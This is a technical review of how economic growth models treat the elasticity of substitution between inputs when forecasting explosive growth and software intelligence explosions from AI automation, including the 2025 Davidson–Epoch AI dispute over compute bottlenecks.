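In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI: A guide to the vast range of possibilities*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) set out what different growth models imply about AI. The elasticity is again between capital and labour, and they consider both AI that raises it and AI that takes over tasks one by one. Davidson refers readers to their review for a careful analysis of a model much like the one with four combinations above. They give their conclusion as a set of conditions and don't estimate how likely those conditions are.

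In an earlier abstract of the review, Trammell and Korinek found that AI which lets capital "self-replicate" typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. The abstract of their September 2025 revision makes stronger claims. It begins with the possibility that systems able to do essentially all work will arrive soon. Trammell and Korinek now write that fully automating production would "robustly" raise growth by a large amount, even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but "may not produce it in isolation". The third row of the table shows one way automated research alone could fall short. Research no longer needs people, but goods production still does, and new ideas get harder to find faster than the machines can make up for it.

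### Why complementarity can drop out

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave the fullest statement of the argument from accumulable inputs in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They tightened the 30% definition slightly by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rapid recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

The argument assumes that AI can do every task and that output can buy every input, including chips, robots, buildings and laboratories.

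1. The economy invests a constant fraction of its output and divides the investment so that all inputs grow in the same proportion.
2. The mix of inputs never changes. The elasticity describes what happens when the mix does change, so its value has no effect on this path.
3. If doubling every input multiplies output by 2^h, then making every input x times as large makes output x^h times as large.
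4. Investment is proportional to output, so x rises at a rate proportional to x^h. In terms of output, dY/dt is proportional to Y^(2 − 1/h).

The exponent 2 − 1/h has the same role as p in the research loop. It exceeds one whenever h does, and this produces a singularity. The derivation does not require σ to be above one. It holds even when σ is zero and every AI researcher needs a laboratory, because the economy builds both.

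h should exceed one because doubling all workers and machines already doubles output, and better technology raises it further. If technology were as easy to expand as machines, h would be two and the exponent would be 1.5.

Technology is harder to expand than machines, so Erdil and Besiroglu derive a separate condition for it:

r + d > 1,

where r is the returns to research and d the returns to scale on the physical inputs that output can buy. For the American economy they put r at about 0.32, so d must exceed 0.68. Davidson's condition for the case with both elasticities above one is the same inequality in other letters. With η = 1 and r = b/(1 − φ), his values give 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2.

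An economy can also grow by more than 30% a year without any technical progress. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with constant returns in which investment buys AI workers and ordinary capital. It grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the cost of an AI worker. They estimate this cost at $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that price, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows at 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the same formula gives about 6%. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots, but it also leaves out future falls in hardware prices.

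### Inputs that stay scarce

The objection is that some inputs are harder to expand than others, a case Erdil and Besiroglu work through in an appendix. If the elasticity σ is 0, the economy must still keep its inputs in proportion, so the input with the lowest returns to investment limits growth. If that input is technology, with r at 0.32, the exponent on output falls from 1.5 to about 0.44, and growth slows down. The elasticity is irrelevant to the argument only if the economy can expand its inputs at similar speeds.

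A fixed input such as land is the extreme case of a bottleneck. Adding land makes the model more conservative, as Davidson intends, but he assumes an elasticity of one between land and all other inputs, which is generous. If the elasticity is instead 0.5 and land starts with a tenth of income, the returns on the other inputs fall from 0.9 to the threshold of 0.68 once those inputs have grown about fourfold. With an elasticity of 0.8, the returns reach that threshold only after the other inputs have grown about 320-fold. Neither review does this calculation or estimates the elasticity it depends on.

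Erdil and Besiroglu instead estimate how far inputs could grow before reaching physical limits. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could grow about a hundredfold. They conclude that even without gains in efficiency, these limits allow explosive growth if the transition takes 20 years or less. The 20-year figure is slightly too generous, since a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, and at the 30% that counts as explosive it would take about seventeen and a half years. For factories and equipment, they note that China has at times grown by about 15% in a year, so the world would need to grow twice as fast. They judge it unlikely that scarce inputs will block explosive growth, which on their scale means a chance of 10% to 33%.

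This reasoning applies only partly to experiments. Over decades an economy can build more chips and laboratories, so it is reasonable to treat them as accumulable. Whitfill and Wu hold a laboratory's chips fixed, so σ matters again in their model. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Neither money nor more AI researchers can shorten a trial that follows patients for five years, although a richer economy can run more trials at once. Erdil and Besiroglu measure research input as a share of output spent on research, which covers both thinking and experiments. Because their model doesn't separate the two, it can't show whether experiments would limit what thinking contributes.

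A few tasks may also remain with people, but Davidson offers several reasons to doubt that this would last. Human abilities may be finite, so machines that matched them all would leave no tasks that only people could do. Firms could reorganise work to avoid the remaining tasks, and a huge amount of automated thinking could go into automating them. If people insist on human carers or priests, the economy of a single group without that preference could still grow explosively. He also points out that although the economy contains a vast array of tasks, no essential one has permanently stopped productivity growth so far. This is fair evidence that hard limits are uncommon, though it comes from a period when growth was about 2% a year.

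### Thirty percent growth with an elasticity below one

Even if people always do some tasks, automating the rest raises output to a new level, and the economy must grow to reach it. Davidson describes this case in words. If only human carers remain irreplaceable, the Baumol effect will eventually hold growth down, but while carers are still a small part of the economy, everything else can grow extremely fast. The only upper bound he gives on growth is vA − δ, the saving rate times output per unit of capital, less depreciation.

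Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the size of the rise. Their σ is a task elasticity, and they assume unlimited input on every automated task. If people still do a fraction 1 − m of tasks, output rises by a factor of (1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ)). The same ceiling follows from the task model of Aghion and colleagues. The table gives their factors and, in brackets, how many years of 30% growth it would take to reach each one.

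| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.33 (ρ = −2) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 (17 years) | 36,000 (40 years) | 64 million (69 years) |
| 10% | 32 (13 years) | 3,200 (31 years) | 1 million (53 years) |
| 25% | 8 (8 years) | 128 (18 years) | 4,100 (32 years) |

A slower transition could still produce explosive growth, though it could also spread the rise in output so thinly that growth never reached 30%. The definition requires only one year above that rate, and when σ is below one, automating the last tasks raises output the most. If σ = 0.5 and one percentage point of all tasks is automated each year, output rises by 2% in the first year, by 23% in the year when the share of tasks not yet automated falls from 10% to 9%, and by 31% when it falls from 8% to 7%. That 31% rise would meet the definition even if automation then stopped permanently.

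Erdil and Besiroglu say the argument behind the factors in the table is the weakest of their three arguments for explosive growth. If AI supplied only nine times as much input on each task as people do now, output could rise about tenfold at most, even with full automation. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far too few to multiply the world's labour. They also admit that they have no good evidence on how many tasks would stay with people.

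The elasticity is just as uncertain. For a plausible range, they cite a statistical review of American studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87 (ρ from about −1.2 to −0.15). With 10% of tasks left to people, output rises 66-fold at the low end of that range and about 50 million-fold at the high end. The range may also overstate the elasticity between tasks. In the task model, the capital–labour elasticity equals the task elasticity only while the set of automated tasks stays the same. In real data, firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

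At the low end, the gain barely meets the definition of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu say in one place that 25% of tasks left to people and an elasticity of one third could plausibly block explosive growth. Elsewhere they say the same values still permit it if the gain comes in less than a decade. Both statements can be true, because these values imply an eightfold rise in output, which averages at least 30% a year only if it takes less than eight years.

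### Verdicts and later revisions

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, rating five unlikely to block explosive growth and four very unlikely to (a 1% to 10% chance each). If the nine were independent, the midpoints of the probability ranges for these two ratings would imply about a 24% chance that none blocked it. In their July 2024 revision, they give a higher estimate, calling explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) if AI can do nearly all work. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low.

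They justify the gap by arguing that the objections hold or fail together, partly because of the elasticity σ. Regulation, unreliable AI and a preference for human workers all keep some tasks with people, which seriously limits growth only if σ is low, so the value of σ strengthens or weakens all three objections at once. They give more weight to another common cause, the general problem-solving power of large numbers of AI systems, which might find ways around many bottlenecks. Their conclusion therefore depends on an elasticity they borrowed from a different pair of inputs, and on a judgement about AI that their models don't include.

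The later review also reports Davidson's 30% estimate as conditional on advanced AI, although he states it without that condition. His conditional estimate was more than one third, so the two reviews disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers.

These views date from 2021 to 2024. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, describes a later model by Davidson, Korinek and two co-authors in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The model assumes an elasticity of one between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks from the tasks that only people can do. The result revises the threshold for an explosion, not its probability. Davidson in 2023, and Erdil and Besiroglu with the GATE model in 2025, turned to simulations, which require a value for every elasticity they include.

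## The values built into calibrated models, 2023 to 2025

A simulation needs an exact value for σ to show how growth changes year by year while AI takes over more of the work. Between 2023 and 2025, three models of the arrival of advanced AI used values of about 0.67, 0.5 and 0.61. All three are task elasticities, so none measures how well thinking can replace experiments. Davidson's model comes closest to covering this.

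### Davidson's two kinds of bottleneck

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, he predicts that this will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

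In Davidson's model, AI takes over a task once someone has trained a large enough system to do it and there are enough chips to run enough copies to replace the people doing it. He measures both requirements in effective compute, which is physical computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. In one of his illustrations, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10^31 operations of training, and AI that can do all of them needs 10^36. At his rough growth rate for effective compute, 100% a year compounded continuously, crossing that gap would take eleven and a half years. Takeoff is shorter only if growth speeds up along the way, as AI improves algorithms and chips and enlarges the economy that pays for them. The elasticity determines how much each stage of automation helps the next.

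The full *Takeoff speeds report* begins with the simple case of σ = 1. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks, research input is

I = L^(1−f) × C^f,

where L is the number of human researchers and C the effective compute that runs AI researchers. Growth in C then adds f times its own rate to the growth of research input. With C growing by 100% a year and human research by 25%, AI becomes the larger source of growth once it does about a quarter of the tasks.

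The full model uses a task elasticity (σ) of about 0.67 (ρ = −0.5), so automated tasks lose importance as their output becomes plentiful. Suppose AI does a quarter of the tasks and at first puts as much work into each task as people put into each of theirs. A 1% increase in AI's work then raises research input by 0.25%. If effective compute grows a hundredfold and AI learns no new tasks, a further 1% adds only about 0.03%. It would add 0.12% at σ = 0.83 and still add 0.25% at σ = 1. So with σ below one, AI can keep accelerating research only if it takes over new tasks quickly enough. Allowing for this and other simplifications, Davidson guesses that AI overtakes human researchers as a source of growth when it does about 35% of the tasks.

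A second elasticity measures how easily cognitive work can substitute for physical inputs. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three CES functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In goods and services, cognitive labour initially receives half of all income. Davidson reports that if capital and technology stay fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold. With γ = 0.5, the ceiling γ^(1/ρ) equals four when ρ = −0.5, which again gives a σ of 0.67. He adds that going from 100 billion to a trillion AI systems, each able to do virtually any cognitive task, might raise output by much less than a factor of two. If the world starts with three billion workers, the formula gives an increase of about a quarter, whereas at σ = 1 output would more than triple.

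For research, he chose values that make physical inputs much less of a constraint. He based this on a thought experiment in which billions of copies of the smartest minds run at 100 times human speed. It seemed to him that they could speed up research enormously, but with today's technology they could not supply people with vastly more goods and services.

Any guess about such a ceiling is also a guess about σ. Davidson attributes 30% of today's chip research to physical capital. With that share, a tenfold ceiling on research implies σ = 0.66, a hundredfold ceiling 0.79 and a thousandfold ceiling 0.85. These ceilings are hard to tell apart by intuition, so the thought experiment supports a higher elasticity for research than for goods but doesn't show how much higher.

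Davidson is inconsistent about how he treats experiments in software research. He says the full model assigns a constant fraction of software research tasks to physical computing power, which could represent experiments, but he says in a footnote that the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments. The same footnote contains one of his strongest results, which is that by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, software efficiency almost always doubles in under six months, even when software progress cannot sustain its own acceleration.

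Without experiments, labour's share of marginal research output (s) is 100% once AI does all the work, and the software loop accelerates whenever the returns to research (r) exceed one. Davidson's central r is 1.25, half the 2.5 suggested by progress in image recognition, because he expected slower progress towards fully general AI. With experiments included, acceleration requires s > 1/r, so labour's share must exceed 80%. If experiments initially accounted for more than 20%, the loop would not accelerate at the outset, and it never would if the elasticity (σ) were one or below.

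### GATE and the path to full automation

*GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, models the world economy as if a single planner ran it. The planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital, aiming for the greatest value of consumption over time. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks, and the remaining computing power runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI has learned. With W for land and other fixed resources, output is

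Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × W^μ,

where T combines the work done on all tasks:

T = [∫ T_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0.

T_i is the work done on task i. People and digital workers are perfect substitutes on any automated task, so σ measures only how easily one task can substitute for another. Epoch allows only values below one because it wants to study bottlenecks. Its central value for σ is 0.61, with a range of 0.17 to 0.83.

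This is close to Davidson's 0.67, but task elasticities don't capture the two models' largest disagreement about bottlenecks, which is how they treat physical capital. In *GATE*, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one. If labour's exponent were 0.6, a thousand times as much work on every task would raise output 63-fold with no new factories. In Davidson's model, the same increase would raise output less than fourfold.

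The differences between the modellers' elasticities matter a great deal while people still do some of the tasks. For each elasticity, the table uses the task-model formula to show the most that T can rise, relative to an economy without automation, when AI supplies unlimited work on the automated tasks.

| σ | Source of the value | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 90% automated, displaced workers stay idle |
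|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | *GATE*, low end | 2.3 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | Korinek and Suh | 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.61 | *GATE*, central | 5.9 | 370 | 37 |
| 0.67 | Davidson | 8 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.83 | *GATE*, high end | 64 | 1 million | 100,000 |

(These are limits implied by the formula, not results of the simulations.)

If capital eventually grows in step with output and no resource is fixed, output can rise by the same factors as T. With 90% of tasks automated and the rest never automated, explosive growth of 30% a year could then last about ten years at the low end of the elasticity range and 53 years at the high end.

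The last two columns show the effect of letting workers move between tasks. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move at once into the remaining tasks, which Epoch calls a relatively aggressive assumption. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and stops working when AI takes it over, which lowers every ceiling tenfold at 90% automation. Reality presumably lies between the two, and may well be closer to the second within a few years of rapid automation.

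In the standard version, Epoch assumes that AI eventually does every task. From then on, T is the total number of human and digital workers and no longer depends on σ, and the economy can expand its labour by building chips. σ still affects how soon that happens. A low σ makes extra digital workers on automated tasks less valuable and automating the next task more urgent, so it should lead the planner to use more computing power for training and less for running existing systems.

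Epoch's model does not treat thinking and experiments as separate inputs to research. Software efficiency grows at a rate that depends on spending on software research and on the efficiency already achieved, and hardware follows an equation of the same form. The model also leaves out the research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, so AI cannot automate it. The value of 0.61 therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli uses the same value for the elasticity between the tasks of AI research.

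### Wages at an elasticity of one half

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh used a task elasticity of 0.5 in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They focus on wages, which in their model depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, where they compete with one another. More capital makes the automated tasks cheaper and raises the value of the work people still do.

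The task model of Aghion and colleagues shows how σ affects this race. In this example, one unit of capital is the amount that does one person's work, and there are 100 units per worker. If workers earn what their last hour of work adds to output, wages first rise with automation and then fall.

| σ | Highest wage, as a multiple of the wage before automation | Tasks automated at that point |
|---|---|---|
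| 0.17 | 60 | 97% |
| 0.50 | 31 | 90% |
| 0.67 | 23 | 85% |
| 0.83 | 18 | 79% |

At every elasticity, the wage returns to its starting level once machines do about 99% of tasks, because a worker is then worth no more than one of the hundred machines. A low elasticity makes the wage peak higher and later, since abundant machines cannot make up for scarce human tasks, but it also makes the final fall steeper. At σ = 0.5, the wage drops by a factor of about 30 as automation rises from 90% to 99%.

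More capital delays the fall in wages. With σ = 0.5, wages peak when 70% of tasks are automated if there are 10 machines per worker, and when 99% are automated if there are 10,000. Wages can therefore rise for decades or collapse early at the same elasticity, depending on how fast the economy builds machines relative to how fast AI automates tasks.

### Borrowing from capital and labour

The three central values all lie between 0.45 and 0.87, the range for capital and labour that Erdil and Besiroglu took from American studies. Economists have good reason to begin with that range, because firms and statistical offices record the data needed to estimate it: wages, the cost of capital, and the amounts of labour and capital used. Nobody keeps comparable records of the price and quantity of individual tasks, including those inside an AI laboratory.

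Applying the estimate from one setting to the other requires several assumptions. Like Erdil and Besiroglu's range, it is too high if the firms in the data were also automating new tasks.

The models also apply the estimate far outside the data. Relative wages and capital costs differ modestly between firms, regions and decades, while a takeoff model may multiply one input by a million. A CES function keeps σ constant over that whole range by definition. Real production might allow easy substitution at first, while firms automate the simplest tasks, and very little later. In that case, studies of small changes would find a high elasticity, and a model that used it would understate the eventual bottleneck.

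An elasticity measured over decades is probably too high for a takeoff that lasts three years, because firms can substitute more when they have more time to redesign buildings and retrain staff. This is less of a problem for research done by AI, which can be reorganised much faster than a factory can.

Finally, capital in these studies means buildings, vehicles and machinery, and labour means everyone's work. Even a careful estimate, such as Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's for manufacturing plants, is based on inputs that have little in common with training runs and AI researchers. Borrowed values are a reasonable guide to the economy as a whole, but for an AI laboratory they amount to a guess that σ is below one, because their precision comes from data on other inputs.

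### Hardware and software as physical complements

Some economists base their case for an elasticity below one on how production works. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, reason that making anything takes physical action, which needs energy, and instructions, which are information. They call whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software. A worker's muscles and a machine can replace each other within hardware, and a worker's mind and a computer program can replace each other within software. Hardware and software, however, are complements.

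Let N be the number of people, K the stock of physical capital and A the level of technology. Then

hardware X = ζN + K

software S = A(hN + ψχK)

output Y = F(X, S).

Here ζ is the physical labour each person supplies, h is human skill, χ is the fraction of capital that consists of computers, and ψ is the skill of their algorithms. Growiec and colleagues suggest a CES function with σ between zero and one as a natural choice for F. Technology appears only in software because they treat all technical progress as better instructions and count a faster machine as more hardware.

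As software becomes abundant, output per unit of hardware approaches a finite limit, F(1, ∞). Before industrialisation, that limit held back output per person, since physical labour and land were scarce and better ideas could not replace them. Industrial machines then made hardware plentiful, so human thinking became the scarce input and wages for it rose. In a digital economy, AI multiplies software along with the number of computers, and hardware becomes scarce again.

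In the long run, growth is steady, as in Pitchford's AK economy, but it could be very fast. Growiec and his co-authors think output might double every two or three years, as computing power and data now do, whereas world output now takes 20 to 30 years. Growth would keep accelerating only if the productivity of hardware could also improve without limit. They rule this out because thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that physical work and computation require.

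A better chip still affects growth when it is counted as more capital. If each year's savings buy more computing power than the last year's, capital accumulates faster and faster. Physical limits on chips mean this acceleration must eventually end, but it could last a long time.

The idea production function has the same structure:

dA/dt = Φ(ζN + K, A^φ(hN + ψχK)).

If chips are fixed and Φ, like F, has constant returns and an elasticity below one, this equation implies that technology can improve by at most a fixed amount per year. The limit holds however good the software becomes, so technology's growth rate falls towards zero. This rules out an explosion for any φ, whereas Whitfill and Wu's version allowed one with σ below one if φ exceeded one. The results differ because past discoveries in this equation make thinking more productive but not experiments. Where a modeller puts A^φ can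 therefore determine whether an explosion is possible, even when σ is settled.

American data fit the account reasonably well. Growiec and colleagues estimate that from 1968 to 2019, digital software grew by 4.8% a year, human cognitive work and physical capital by 2.8% each, and physical labour by 0.8%, so software as a whole outgrew hardware. These estimates don't test whether software and hardware are complements, because the production function fitted to the data already has σ below one. Growiec and colleagues also split hardware from software only roughly, assuming, for instance, that people in more manual jobs use equipment with less software in it.

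The physical argument makes a strong case that production needs some hardware, but this alone does not put σ below one. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, where σ equals one, output is zero without hardware, yet unlimited software produces unlimited output from a single machine. For software and hardware to be complements, there must also be a limit to what a given machine can do with a given supply of energy, however good its instructions are. Such a limit is very plausible for moving materials, but the argument does not establish how high it is. With equal initial shares, a σ of 0.95 would put it at about half a million times today's output.

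### Saturating returns to intelligence

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, divide the economy into a physical and an intelligence sector, whose outputs P and Q combine through a CES function. In the notation used here,

Y = [γP^ρ + (1 − γ)Q^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0.

If P stays fixed, output cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) × P, and each addition to Q contributes less than the one before. They call this intelligence saturation. It is the same ceiling that limits research when chips are fixed, applied here to the whole economy. They present it as a correction to economists who treat AI like any other capital and to computer scientists who extrapolate AI's growth to everything else.

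AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment does, so in the model, intelligence tasks are automated first and people move into physical work. In the baseline simulation, wages rise with automation and later fall. They can fall only if the intelligence sector's share of employment shrinks, and even then they can keep growing if output rises enough. At high levels of automation, wages fall more steeply when the outputs of the two sectors are easier to substitute, so a bottleneck in the physical sector protects the wages of people who work there.

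After full automation, more AI still raises wages, but by less and less, while more physical capital keeps raising them. How much AI can achieve then depends on how fast the physical sector grows. The gains from AI level off if the stock of robots, factories and laboratories is fixed. If AI can design cheaper robots and run the factories that build them, the physical sector grows too, and so does the limit on what AI can achieve. Kording and Marinescu assume that physical capital cannot expand as fast as software, which is a safe assumption over months but much less certain over a decade.

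## The 2025 dispute over compute as a limit on automated AI research

In 2025, two research groups disagreed over what estimates of σ for machines and workers in factories imply for an AI laboratory. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that runaway progress was possible on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI argued that a shortage of experiments would end such progress early. In April, Davidson, writing for Forethought, replied that economists' estimates of σ are too low for AI research.

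### An explosion with σ at one

In Eth and Davidson's simplest model, AI researchers only write papers and run no experiments. Each writes one paper a month, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Suppose one researcher must write two papers to achieve the first doubling. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress fizzles out. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

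Eth and Davidson base their estimates of the returns to research (r) on measured values such as 1.4 for image recognition. They raise these values by up to a factor of two for new capabilities, and by up to another factor of two for techniques that improve a finished model, to reach a range of roughly 1 to 4. But the measurements come from years when computing power grew quickly, so the extra experiments it allowed may explain some of the progress. Researchers may also have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Eth and Davidson therefore halve the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware.

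Their text doesn't mention σ, but Davidson wrote soon afterwards that it had assumed ρ = 0, which means σ = 1. The halving is consistent with that. At σ = 1, an explosion requires (1 − γ)r > 1, so if experiments account for half of research effort, r is effectively halved. Scarce experiments then make an explosion less likely, but they don't set an upper limit on research.

### Epoch's objection

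In Epoch AI's essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett concede that a software explosion might be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they doubt that effort alone could improve software by many orders of magnitude. Research also needs data from experiments, and if thinking and experiments are complements, acceleration lasts only until researchers need more chips to run experiments.

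They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, an explosion would fizzle out at that value before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson wasn't sure where this figure came from, but the rule that acceleration requires s > 1/r reproduces it. If s, labour's share of marginal research output, starts at one half and σ is 0.7, acceleration never starts for r of 2 or less. For r between 2 and about 3.7, it ends before cognitive labour has grown tenfold. Nearly all of Eth and Davidson's range for r is below 3.7, even before they halve it. Progress would continue without accelerating, at up to five times today's research effort.

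Epoch AI's other evidence is that, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author on explosive growth, noted that the two rates had also matched before deep learning and in other kinds of software. The pattern suggests that experiments matter, but Erdil and Barnett admit it doesn't show how well thinking could replace them.

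The coincidence may even count against a low σ. With σ below one, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the slower-growing input. If computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers, as seems likely, software should have kept pace with labour rather than with computing power. If the two inputs grew equally fast, every value of σ predicts the same research effort, because doubling both inputs always doubles it.

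Erdil and Barnett also observe that programming libraries and coding assistants have automated much of the work in research without an explosion. They say this is evidence about the elasticity between research tasks, and only indirectly about experiments. They conclude that an explosion is unlikely by default, though σ could be one or higher in AI research. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects a software explosion mainly because experimental compute and real-world data are limited.

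### Working backwards from a ceiling

Davidson replied in the note on compute bottlenecks that Forethought published in April 2025. He asks how fast research could go if a laboratory suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but only today's chips, rather than estimating σ from data. With γ at one half, economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15 imply ceilings on research speed of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore rejects most of the economists' range and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

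He bases these judgements on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant thinking could do, such as shrinking experiments, stopping failing ones early, finding better ideas and optimising every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory offers much less room for such gains, so he thinks manufacturing data overstate the bottleneck.

The σ that a given ceiling implies depends on γ, compute's present share of research effort. If γ is 0.3, ceilings of 10 and 30 imply σ of 0.66 and 0.74, on either side of Epoch AI's 0.7. If γ is two thirds, they imply 0.85 and 0.89. Duplicated effort also raises the implied σ. So someone who shares Davidson's intuitions about ceilings could still accept the manufacturing estimate, but only if they believe compute now matters less than thinking. Davidson also leaves sceptics free to accept a low ceiling.

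Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. He gives it a 10% to 40% chance despite compute bottlenecks.

The table shows how strongly that forecast depends on σ. It lists how long better algorithms would take to raise effective compute 100,000-fold. The calculations assume that algorithms now improve threefold a year, that AI immediately multiplies cognitive labour a thousandfold, that thinking and experiments start with equal shares, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

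| σ | ρ | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 102 years | 22 years |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 22 years | 5 years |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.7 years | 1 year |
| 1 | 0 | 4 months | under 2 months |

(These times follow from the CES formula and the research loop, and are not Davidson's.)

At r = 3, only values of ρ in the upper half of his range meet the one-year deadline. At r = 2, ρ must be even closer to zero. Even someone who accepts his ceilings can therefore reasonably assign a probability well below one half.

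### Research techniques that need less compute

Davidson also gives reasons why σ might be higher in AI research than in the data. One is that studies of longer periods tend to find higher elasticities. He takes an explanation from Charles Jones, who suggested in 2003 that firms must at first fit extra workers into existing production methods, but later invent methods that suit the inputs they have. In Jones's model, as Forethought describes it, σ is one in the long run.

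A small example shows how new techniques can raise σ. Suppose each technique uses inputs in fixed proportions and yields the smaller of aK and bL, where a is research effort per unit of compute and b is research effort per unit of labour. Techniques that get more from compute get less from labour, according to

a^γ b^(1−γ) = 1.

The best technique wastes neither input, so aK = bL = F. Substituting a = F/K and b = F/L gives F = K^γ L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas function. A laboratory that can choose among all the techniques therefore has a σ of one, even though no single technique allows any substitution between the inputs.

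This works only if there is always another technique that needs less compute. If a can't rise above some maximum, research effort again has a ceiling, equal to that maximum times K. With Jones's idea, the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can keep reducing the compute that each discovery needs.

Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could plausibly divide up work differently that quickly, but finding a way to learn more from fewer experiments is itself a research project, and the laboratory has to test any new method on the same chips it uses for other experiments. Long-run growth data also leave σ uncertain. Stable income shares fit a σ of one, but Aghion and colleagues reproduced them with σ below one and continuing automation.

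Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which infinitely many AI systems carry out the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so thinking can in principle replace any experiment. He agrees that no laboratory could do this. The AI systems would also need chips to think with, probably far more than the experiment would.

### Better researchers and other routes

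Economic data record what happens when firms employ more workers, but an intelligence explosion would also make researchers smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one.

If skill counts only as more labour, greater skill does not raise the ceiling, which Forethought defines as applying to researchers of any number, speed and intelligence. Skill raises the ceiling only if better researchers also learn more from each experiment. The survey is still hard to reconcile with a low σ, because with equal shares, σ = 0.7 caps the gain from unlimited labour at about fivefold, less than the respondents expected from human talent alone. The comparison is imperfect because they started from a laboratory of median researchers, where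 talent would be scarcer than it is today. Eight guesses are also weak evidence against a large body of economic data, even if those data come from another industry.

Davidson also argues that AI can improve by several routes, and that progress can continue as long as one of them avoids the bottleneck. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in stages, needs few large experiments. Better data or experimental design might also be enough. Each route has its own σ, and a laboratory would choose the route with the most favourable σ.

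The argument is sound in the limit, but a minor route can take a long time to matter. Suppose 99% of progress today comes from research with σ = 0.71 and 1% from a route with σ = 1, and γ = 0.5 for both. After a thousandfold increase in labour on each, the second route adds only about 7% to the progress from the first. After a millionfold increase, it supplies nearly two thirds of all progress. These figures assume that ideas for the second route never run out, but ideas for making better use of an unchanged model may well run out.

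### When experiments get cheaper too

Davidson also disputes the assumption that the number of experiments is fixed. Experiments need compute, but better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. Eth and Davidson write that if better algorithms made it possible to train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run such an experiment.

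Let A be the quality of the algorithms, as before. If a doubling of A halves the compute needed for an experiment, the laboratory can run A × K experiments of a given kind. Its cognitive labour is A × L₀, where L₀ is the labour it would have at A = 1. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, so

F(AK, AL₀) = A × F(K, L₀).

Research effort is proportional to A whatever the value of σ. Putting this into the idea production function gives

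dA/dt = constant × A^(φ+λ).

Growth is explosive if φ + λ exceeds one, or if r exceeds one when φ is below one. The elasticity affects only the constant, and so the initial speed. Growth can be explosive even with fixed proportions (σ = 0), because both inputs grow together. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about an economy that builds all its inputs works the same way.

The number of useful experiments may grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers. Suppose it grows only as A^e, with e between zero and one. If σ is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits research effort, which then grows as A^e, and the condition becomes e × r > 1. With r = 1.5, e must be above two thirds. With e = 0, the number of experiments is fixed again and the ceiling returns.

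Sceptics can defend e = 0 by changing what counts as an experiment. Perhaps researchers learn much only from near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. If each uses 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run 100 at a time, and better algorithms make each experiment more powerful without increasing that number.

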